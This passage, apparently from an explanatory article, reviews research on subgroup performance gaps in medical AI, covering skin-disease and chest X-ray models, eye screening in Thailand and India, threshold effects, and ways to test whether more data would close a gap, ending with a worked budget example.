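| Primary-care doctors | 13% | 22% | 17% | 47% |

Without help, the dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right 5 percentage points less often on dark skin than on light skin. The gap for primary-care doctors was 3 points, and the software's suggestions widened it by another 5. Groh and colleagues found no significant widening among dermatologists.

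Patients with dark skin probably still benefited. About a third of the images showed dark skin, so an average gain of 9 points and a 5-point increase in the gap would mean that primary-care doctors improved by roughly 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark skin.

Groh and colleagues suggest that the software prompted doctors to consider diseases they couldn't rule out, and that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. The Lyme disease rash, for example, is typically a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but can look brown, black or purple on darker skin. Consistent with this explanation, primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin before they got any help. But the experiment didn't test the explanation directly, and the doctors had only one photograph and no medical history.

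The screen layout also affected accuracy. Putting the button for adopting the suggestion as the leading diagnosis at the bottom of the list instead of the top lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by 12 percentage points among dermatologists and 7 among primary-care doctors. These effects are about as large as the benefit of the software.

More images of dark skin would not address the cause Groh and colleagues propose, because the software was already as accurate on dark skin as on light. Instead, doctors would need more training in how diseases look on dark skin, and developers would need to test doctors and software together.

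Doctors' follow-up decisions can also create a gap. The dermatologists said they would order biopsies for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a potentially fatal cancer, less often on dark skin than on light skin. If they did the same in their clinics, they would miss more of these cancers on dark skin, and developers would get fewer biopsy-confirmed images of those cases for training.

### From one hospital to another

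A model can be fair at the hospital that supplied its training data and unfair elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. Standard training left large gaps, such as a 20-point difference in the rate of missed enlarged hearts between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Several methods designed to remove demographic shortcuts closed such gaps with little loss of AUROC.

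The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUROC in Boston generally had a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another three, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly linked to smaller gaps elsewhere.

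One example involves a model moved from Stanford to Boston. At Stanford, the share of ill patients whom the model called healthy differed by only 0.1 percentage points between men and women. In Boston, that share was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points.

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff, Harris and colleagues looked for the causes of a similar failure. They trained a skin-disease model on 12,024 American cases. Its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 points between age groups on new American cases, but by 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

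They checked three possible differences between the countries:

- The patients: the Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40.
- The diseases among patients of the same age and sex: among women over 65, for instance, eczema and psoriasis were less common in the Colombian data.
- The images of the same disease in similar patients: for one condition in older women, a typical Colombian case had five photographs and a typical American case had three.

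All three differed, so correcting for disease mix alone might not have restored fairness here. That correction did recover much of the accuracy that Google's skin model lost at new clinics.

Even moving a model within one hospital can change which patients it serves badly. Schrouff and colleagues also trained a model to predict long stays using data from a Boston hospital's general intensive-care units, then tested it on the cardiac units. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 to 2.7 points, and patients aged 45 to 64 went from under-served to over-served.

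### Which model should a developer choose?

A developer often has to choose a model before seeing any data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared rules for making this choice in 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and patient attribute. One rule was to pick, from the models with nearly the best overall performance, the one whose internal representations revealed the least about patients' age, sex or race. This worked better than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston.

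Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, show that this rule can backfire if a developer takes it to the extreme. If the representations contain no information at all about the subgroup, the model has to flag the same share of people in each. That forces it to make mistakes when a disease is more common in one subgroup:

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ difference between the shares of A and B who are ill

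If 20% of group A and 10% of group B are ill, the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 10 percentage points, however much training data the developer has.

In one experiment by Parikh and colleagues, on a Dutch dataset of tabular records, removing nearly all the demographic information cut the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71 and widened the gap in error rates from 0.05 to 0.31. But on two chest X-ray tasks, the same approach removed less of the information and roughly halved the gap. They think incomplete removal may explain the benefits that earlier studies found, which would reconcile their results with those of Yang and colleagues.

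Making the representations similar only among people with the same diagnosis gave better results. On the X-ray tasks, this reduced the gaps in error rates from 0.10 to 0.02 and from 0.09 to 0.01, while the AUROC fell by only 0.01. There is also a proof that this kind of similarity still holds at a new hospital where the disease is more or less common in one subgroup, provided the disease looks the same there. The proof does not cover hospitals whose images differ.

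A hospital that collects correctly labelled X-rays from its own patients can measure this kind of gap on its own equipment, and may be able to reduce it by retraining the model. *Local Adaptation Improves Accuracy of Deep Learning* (2020), a chest X-ray study, recommends investing in research in the region where a tool will be used. Using another hospital's records instead is riskier, as the intensive-care experiments showed.

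### Eye screening in Thailand

Google brought its eye-screening software to 11 clinics in Thailand, which had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Nurses had been sending photographs to specialists and waiting up to ten weeks for an answer. The software could in principle give one in under ten minutes.

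For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed the nurses who used the system. They found that the software needed better photographs than the clinics could reliably produce. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, nurses often took the photographs in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of them. The photographs also had to be sent over the internet, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited the clinic to ten patients in two hours.

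Patients whose photographs failed had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was hardest for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. The researchers studied clinics, not demographic groups, but patients at a clinic too bright for good photographs are also a subgroup, and software that is equally accurate on good photographs will serve them worse. As with underexposed photographs of faces, more training data could help only a little, while a darker room and a better connection would help more directly.

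The team also had eye specialists review rejected photographs alongside the patient's records, so that only patients who needed a referral had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

Later results were good when the software could read the photograph. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary-care sites. The software detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, with about the same rate of false alarms. The trial excluded people whose eyes nobody could photograph. A 2026 review, Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, reports that the software rejected 8% to 39% of images in Thailand.

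### Who gets a readable photograph?

Google's software has since screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites. Among the photographs it could grade, the software detected 97.0% of severe cases. It graded the other 3.0% as moderate, which still led to a referral.

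The software rejected the photographs of 32.5% of patients over 60, compared with 14.9% of younger patients. The difference between men (22.2%) and women (19.5%) was much smaller. Older people more often have cloudy lenses and pupils that don't open fully, so a single quality threshold rejects more of their photographs. The software referred everyone whose photographs it rejected, so they weren't overlooked, but a larger share of older patients had to make a trip they may not have needed.

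Some of those rejections were avoidable. The software rejected 947 photographs, while the ophthalmologists who checked the sample found only 596 ungradable, so they could grade at least 351 of the rejected ones. Google had set a strict quality threshold to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis, and Brant and colleagues say each institution could in principle adjust it. A looser threshold would spare some older patients a trip but might cause more wrong diagnoses. More training photographs of older eyes might improve that trade-off, except where a dense cataract hides the retina.

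### One threshold, two sensitivities

As with face matching, a shared threshold can create a gap that AUROC doesn't show. Suppose the software gives each person a risk score. In subgroup A, healthy people average 40 and ill people 60. In subgroup B, the averages are 5 points lower, at 35 and 55, perhaps because B's clinics use a different scanner. Scores follow a bell curve around each average, with a standard deviation of 10. The AUROC is 0.92 in both subgroups, because ill people average 20 points more than healthy people in each.

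| Threshold for an alert | Sensitivity, A | Sensitivity, B | Gap | False alarms, A | False alarms, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93% | 84% | 9 points | 31% | 16% |
| 50 | 84% | 69% | 15 points | 16% | 7% |
| 60 | 50% | 31% | 19 points | 2% | 1% |

If a hospital raised the threshold from 50 to 60 because it had too few staff to follow up alerts, the gap would widen from 15 to 19 points even though the model had not changed. Thresholds of 50 for A and 45 for B would give both subgroups a sensitivity of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%.

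This correction needs only a little local data. About 80 ill people from B would be enough to estimate the software's sensitivity there to within 10 percentage points, far fewer than a developer would need to retrain the model. The hospital would also have to know which subgroup each patient belongs to. That is easy if the subgroups are defined by scanner, but much harder to do and to justify if they are defined by race.

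Resetting one shared threshold at each new hospital may not be enough. Yang and colleagues chose thresholds separately for each dataset and still found that fairness often failed to transfer.

### What happens after an alert?

Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) show in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* how much a clinic can improve without retraining a model. At a community health centre in Punjab, they darkened a room by sealing its windows, had patients sit there for at least two minutes so their pupils would widen, and trained the staff who took the photographs for 15 days.

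Over the next four and a half months, agreement between the software and human experts about which photographs were good enough to grade rose from 0 to 0.74, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers credit better photographs, since the model had no further training in that period. An American report in The Hospitalist similarly concludes that photographers in primary care need monitoring as well as initial training.

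Even with better photographs, many referred patients did not see a doctor. The Punjab centre referred 64 people, and the researchers reached 28 of them by telephone. Only 9 of the 28 had seen an ophthalmologist. Of the other 19, 11 said they hadn't gone because it was harvest season. Others mentioned a lack of time, family support or money of their own.

Duggal and colleagues did not compare attendance between subgroups, but differences in attendance would create a gap in care even if the software were perfectly fair. Suppose the software detects 90% of cases in both group A and group B, and 80% of the people it refers from A see a doctor but only 30% of those from B do. Then 72% of the ill people in A will reach a doctor, compared with 27% in B. Collecting enough data to detect every case in B would raise that 27% only to 30%. If transport or appointments outside the harvest doubled B's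 attendance instead, it would rise to 54%.

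## How can one tell beforehand whether more data will help?

A developer who finds a gap can run several tests before paying for new data. Learning curves, allocation sweeps and inspecting the model's internals all use data the developer already has, so they require little more than computing time. However, they all depend on the recorded labels being correct. Checking the labels, the predicted outcome and the instrument requires outside evidence, and the results can overturn any conclusion drawn from the first three tests.

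### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a subgroup's error against the number of training examples from that subgroup. To draw one, a developer trains models on random samples of, say, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 people from the subgroup and tests each model on the same held-out people. Chen and colleagues repeated this 50 times at each size and averaged the results. More data will probably help if the curve is still falling at the largest size, but the money is probably better spent elsewhere if it has flattened.

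The effect of more data depends on whether the developer enlarges the whole dataset or only one subgroup's part of it. In the book-review data, only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. When Chen and colleagues enlarged the whole dataset, errors fell for both sexes but the gap remained. The fitted curves levelled off at almost the same error (0.0011 for men and 0.0013 for women), which suggested that the gap came from a shortage of data. They then held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to an equal number. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's.

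Among cancer patients in the intensive-care notes, the model's error rate ranged from 12% to 30% between ethnic groups. Here, however, the learning curve suggested that more patients would not help. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and more detailed medical histories instead.

A flat stretch in a learning curve doesn't prove that more data won't help. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) drew learning curves for many kinds of model on 265 datasets and found that about 14% departed significantly from the usual shape. Some got worse and then recovered, some got worse and stayed worse, and some improved suddenly. Such departures occurred in under 2% of curves for gradient-boosted trees but in 28% for a basic neural network. The datasets were tables, so the rates may differ for images.

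Forecasts from a pilot sample are also much less reliable for a large expansion of the data than for a modest one. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) fitted their scaling model to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books. They used it to choose the mix of new reviews that should minimise the error on the worse-served genre. On average, this mix did better than an equal split or the natural proportions, without raising the overall error. But when they repeated this with ten different pilots, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost 0% to 4% for 5,000 new reviews, and from almost 0% to 82% for 40,000.

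### Allocation sweeps

An allocation sweep keeps the training set the same size and changes only the share that comes from each subgroup. The chest X-ray and heart-scan experiments used sweeps to study bias, and a developer can use them to plan a data purchase. *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?* (Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman, 2025) presents two plots based on this idea.

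They build the "representation association plot" in four steps:

1. Draw equal numbers of ill people from each subgroup, and equal numbers of healthy people. If a study has 30,000 women, 600 of them ill, and 20,000 men, 500 of them ill, this leaves 500 ill and 19,500 healthy people of each sex.
2. Divide these people into three parts with the same make-up, and use two parts for training and one for testing, in rotation.
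3. Draw training sets in which women make up 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%. Every set has the same number of people and the same number of ill people, so neither the amount of data nor the disease rate can explain a change in performance.
4. Test each model separately on women, on men and on a mixture that matches the original study.

They repeat the procedure 20 times because the first step discards data. A sloping line means the subgroup's share of the data affects performance. Two flat lines with a space between them mean that a performance gap exists but changing the shares won't close it, at least with this much data.

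The "representation expansion plot" varies the amount of data. Its two horizontal axes show the number of training examples from each subgroup, and its height shows the AUROC for one of them. Here the subgroups keep their natural disease rates, since newly recruited people would have them too. If the surface rises in both directions, more data from either subgroup helps. If it rises only with data from the measured subgroup, the developer should recruit from that subgroup. If it falls as the other subgroup's data increases, separate models may work better.

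Vethman and colleagues tried both plots on Lifelines, a study of 167,729 people in the north of the Netherlands. Their models used information from participants' first visit to predict who would later develop heart disease or type 2 diabetes. About 2.4% of participants developed heart disease and 1% developed diabetes. The table shows the results of the association plots for gradient-boosted trees.

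| Subgroups | Heart disease | Type 2 diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 and over 50 | Performance depended on the mix | Small gap (AUROC about 0.96 and 0.94), whatever the mix |
| With and without higher education | Gap, whatever the mix | Gap, whatever the mix |
| Men and women | Gap, whatever the mix | No gap |

For heart disease, performance on older people improved until they made up about half of the training data and then levelled off. Performance on younger people held steady until older people exceeded about 60% of it. Vethman and colleagues therefore suggest a training set with 50% to 60% older people.

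The expansion plots showed that whether more data helps can depend on the model. With gradient-boosted trees, adding heart-disease data from one age group made little difference to predictions for the other. With logistic regression, adding data from younger people made predictions for older people worse, so the researchers strongly advised a separate model for older people. For diabetes, more data from either age group helped.

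The flat lines for men and women are good evidence that recruiting more of one sex would not close the heart-disease gap, but they don't show what causes it. The heart-disease labels came from a survey question, so if one sex more often had heart disease without knowing it, neither plot would show this. The diabetes labels are more reliable because they came from blood tests.

### Looking inside the model

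A sweep can require hundreds of models, which takes a lot of compute if each one needs hours of training. In *Representation Invariance and Allocation* (2025), later revised as *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues propose a test that takes less. The developer runs an existing model on labelled examples and measures how differently it represents the two subgroups.

For each number in the model's internal representation, the developer draws one histogram per subgroup, using only people with the same label, and calculates

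distance = ½ × Σ |p − q|

where p and q are the shares of the two subgroups that fall in each bar, and Σ means the sum over all bars. The distance is 0 if the histograms are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The developer then averages it over all the numbers in the representation.

To test whether this distance predicts the value of a subgroup's data, Alloula and colleagues varied the subgroup's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, using coloured digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments. The slope of accuracy against a subgroup's share ranged from 0 to 0.14, where 0.14 means that accuracy rises by 14 percentage points as the share goes from 0% to 100%. The table gives average gains for some of the attributes when the researchers retrained the whole model.

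| Dataset | Attribute | Gain in accuracy, 0% to 100% share |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or lateral view | 3.4 points |
| | Portable or fixed machine | 2.6 |
| | Sex | 0.4 |
| | White or non-white | −0.3 |
| Skin lesions | Source of the image | 12.9 |
| | Sex | 5.8 |
| | Random halves | −1.0 |
| Online comments | Mentions sexual orientation or not | 9.4 |
| | Mentions race or not | 3.7 |
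| | Random halves | 0.8 |

The random halves give a rough estimate of the noise, about a point in two of the datasets. Sex hardly mattered for chest X-rays but mattered for skin lesions, so a developer can't assume that an attribute unimportant in one task will be unimportant in another.

In all three real datasets, greater distance between subgroups was associated with greater sensitivity to their shares of the training data. Starting accuracy was significantly correlated with this sensitivity in two of the datasets, and class imbalance (an uneven split between positive and negative labels) in one. A subgroup's rarity in the original training data was not significantly correlated with it in any of the three.

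The researchers' theorem explains part of this pattern. It limits how much changing the subgroups' shares of the training data can matter when representations are similar. With a distance of 0.05 and no change in overall accuracy, a subgroup could gain or lose at most 10 points. The theorem assumes a yes-or-no prediction, a fixed representation with only the last layer retrained, training sets that differ only in the subgroups' shares, and the same test population.

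The theorem sets only an upper limit, so a large distance doesn't guarantee any benefit. It also uses the distance between whole representations, which can be much larger than the distance a developer would measure by averaging over single numbers. Small samples also inflate the measured distance. Even random halves of the skin images appeared so far apart that the limit was above 50 points.

A more practical test used two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. Both models' representations differed more by X-ray view and type of machine than by age, ethnicity or sex. Balancing the training data by view or machine raised average subgroup accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect, as Alloula and colleagues had predicted from the representations.

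The method is therefore a useful way to decide which attributes deserve a full sweep, but not how much data to buy.

### Checks that don't trust the labels

Rolf and colleagues warn that if annotators systematically misrepresent some groups, the allocation of data across groups that best fits the annotators' labels won't serve the real goal. A developer needs to make three more checks before paying for data.

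The quickest check is to ask whether the model predicts the outcome that matters. This may take only a meeting, so it should come before any computing. The developer writes down what decision the software will support and compares that with what the model predicts. If another measure of the goal is available, the developer can also check whether people from different subgroups with the same score differ on that measure, as Black and white patients with the same cost-based score differed in illness.

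Next, the developer compares the instrument with a reference on the same people, as researchers compare oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements. The developer should calculate the average error and its spread for each subgroup, particularly near the decision cut-off.

Checking the labels usually costs the most. The developer takes a random sample from each subgroup and compares its labels with an independent standard. The sample has to include people recorded as healthy, because checking only those recorded as ill would reveal false diagnoses but not missed ones.

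### When the test sample is small

All of these checks require enough people to test. If the true sensitivity is 80% in one subgroup and 70% in another, a developer needs about 290 ill people from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate of heart disease in Lifelines, that means following about 12,000 people from each subgroup.

Testing many subgroups creates the opposite problem. With 20 independent comparisons and no real gaps, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) offers software that corrects for this and gives a margin of error for each result. The software compares each subgroup with people who share none of its defining attributes, because comparing every possible pair would require far more tests. Sutariya and Petersen also warn against the most common measure of calibration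 error, which changes with sample size even when calibration stays the same.

Sutariya and Petersen applied the software to a chest X-ray model and found a significant gap between racial groups in specificity, the share of people without a given label whom the model classifies correctly. They found no significant gap in AUROC. The groups had similar ROC curves, but the shared cut-off fell at a different point on each, which suggests changing the cut-offs before getting more data. However, the test set had only about 35 positive examples of the relevant label per group. By a rough calculation, that gives each AUROC a margin of error of about 0.09, so the study could have missed a moderate gap in AUROC.

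Some methods improve estimates from small samples by borrowing information from other subgroups. An estimate for older Black women, for example, can draw on results for older people, Black people and women. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates even for groups of fewer than 25 people. *SureMap* (2024) improved on that method in tests on two datasets, with the largest gains for the smallest groups. However, borrowing information can make a subgroup with an unusual problem look more like the others than it is.

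### When subgroup records are missing

Lifelines records ethnicity, but only 1.3% of its participants are non-Western migrants, compared with nearly 15% of the Dutch population, so Vethman and colleagues could not test whether the models worked for this group or whether more data would help. In such cases, the developer should collect test data first. A few hundred well-labelled cases may be enough to find a large gap, and the developer can use them again to check any remedy.

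If nobody recorded the attribute, the developer can ask a sample of people to report it, or search for groups of similar cases on which the model does badly. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tests groups found by such a search the same way as predefined ones, by comparing each with everyone else and correcting for the number of comparisons. A discovered group may share a type of scanner rather than a demographic attribute, which is also useful to know.

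The recorded attribute may also be the wrong one to act on. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained 306 models to compare ways of grouping the same data. Some groupings made the results worse than no correction. They conclude that a gap between two groups doesn't justify using those groups to fix it. For instance, a gap between men and women on chest X-rays may call for balancing the data by whether patients have a chest drain instead of by sex. Developers should therefore run their sweeps on equipment and image type as well as on demographic attributes.

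### Spending $300,000

Suppose a hospital trained software to detect a lung disease on X-rays, using 40,000 X-rays from subgroup A and 5,000 from subgroup B. It has $300,000 to close a performance gap between the two subgroups. A new X-ray from B costs $40 to collect and label in the usual way, from a radiologist's report. A follow-up scan that reliably shows whether a patient has the disease costs $150.

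The hospital sets a separate cut-off for each subgroup, so that 10% of the people recorded as healthy get a false alarm. It then works through the checks, with these invented results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Outcome | The software predicts the disease that doctors want to find |
| Instrument | The X-ray machines used for A and B give matching images of a test object |
| Gap, from 300 recorded cases per subgroup | Software misses 15% in A and 30% in B |
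| Learning curve for B, at 1,250, 2,500 and 5,000 X-rays | Misses 38%, 33% and 30% |
| Sweep with 5,000 X-rays in total, 0%, 50% and 100% from B | Misses 44%, 36% and 35% in B |
| Distance between representations | 0.15 for A and B, 0.05 for random halves |
| Follow-up scans of 300 random patients per subgroup | 60 ill in each; radiologists had recorded 54 in A and 36 in B |

The gap of 15 points has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is probably real. The learning curve, the sweep and the representations all give modest support for buying X-rays from B. The last improvement on the curve amounts to nine patients out of 300. If each doubling of the data keeps bringing three-fifths of the previous improvement, another 5,000 X-rays would cut the misses from 30% to about 28%, and unlimited data would cut them to about 25%.

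The follow-up scans change the decision because they show that radiologists had missed 40% of the ill patients in B, compared with 10% in A. These missed cases could also explain why the other tests suggested collecting more data. To reproduce B's records, a model has to learn which cases B's radiologists overlook, and it can learn that only from B's X-rays.

The scans also show that the gap is about twice as large as the hospital thought. The software flagged 49 of the 60 ill patients in A but only 31 of the 60 in B, including 6 of the 24 whom the radiologists had missed.

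The 600 scans cost $90,000, which leaves $210,000, enough for 5,250 more X-rays from B with the usual labels. But even if the software learned from those X-rays to find every case that radiologists record, it would still miss most of the others.

The hospital should instead spend the money on about 1,100 new patients from B who each get an X-ray and a follow-up scan, at $190 per patient. About 220 of them will be ill, including nearly 90 whom the radiologists would have missed. The hospital can fine-tune the software on these patients and keep the 600 it has already scanned for testing. It can then draw a new learning curve from the confirmed labels before asking for more money.
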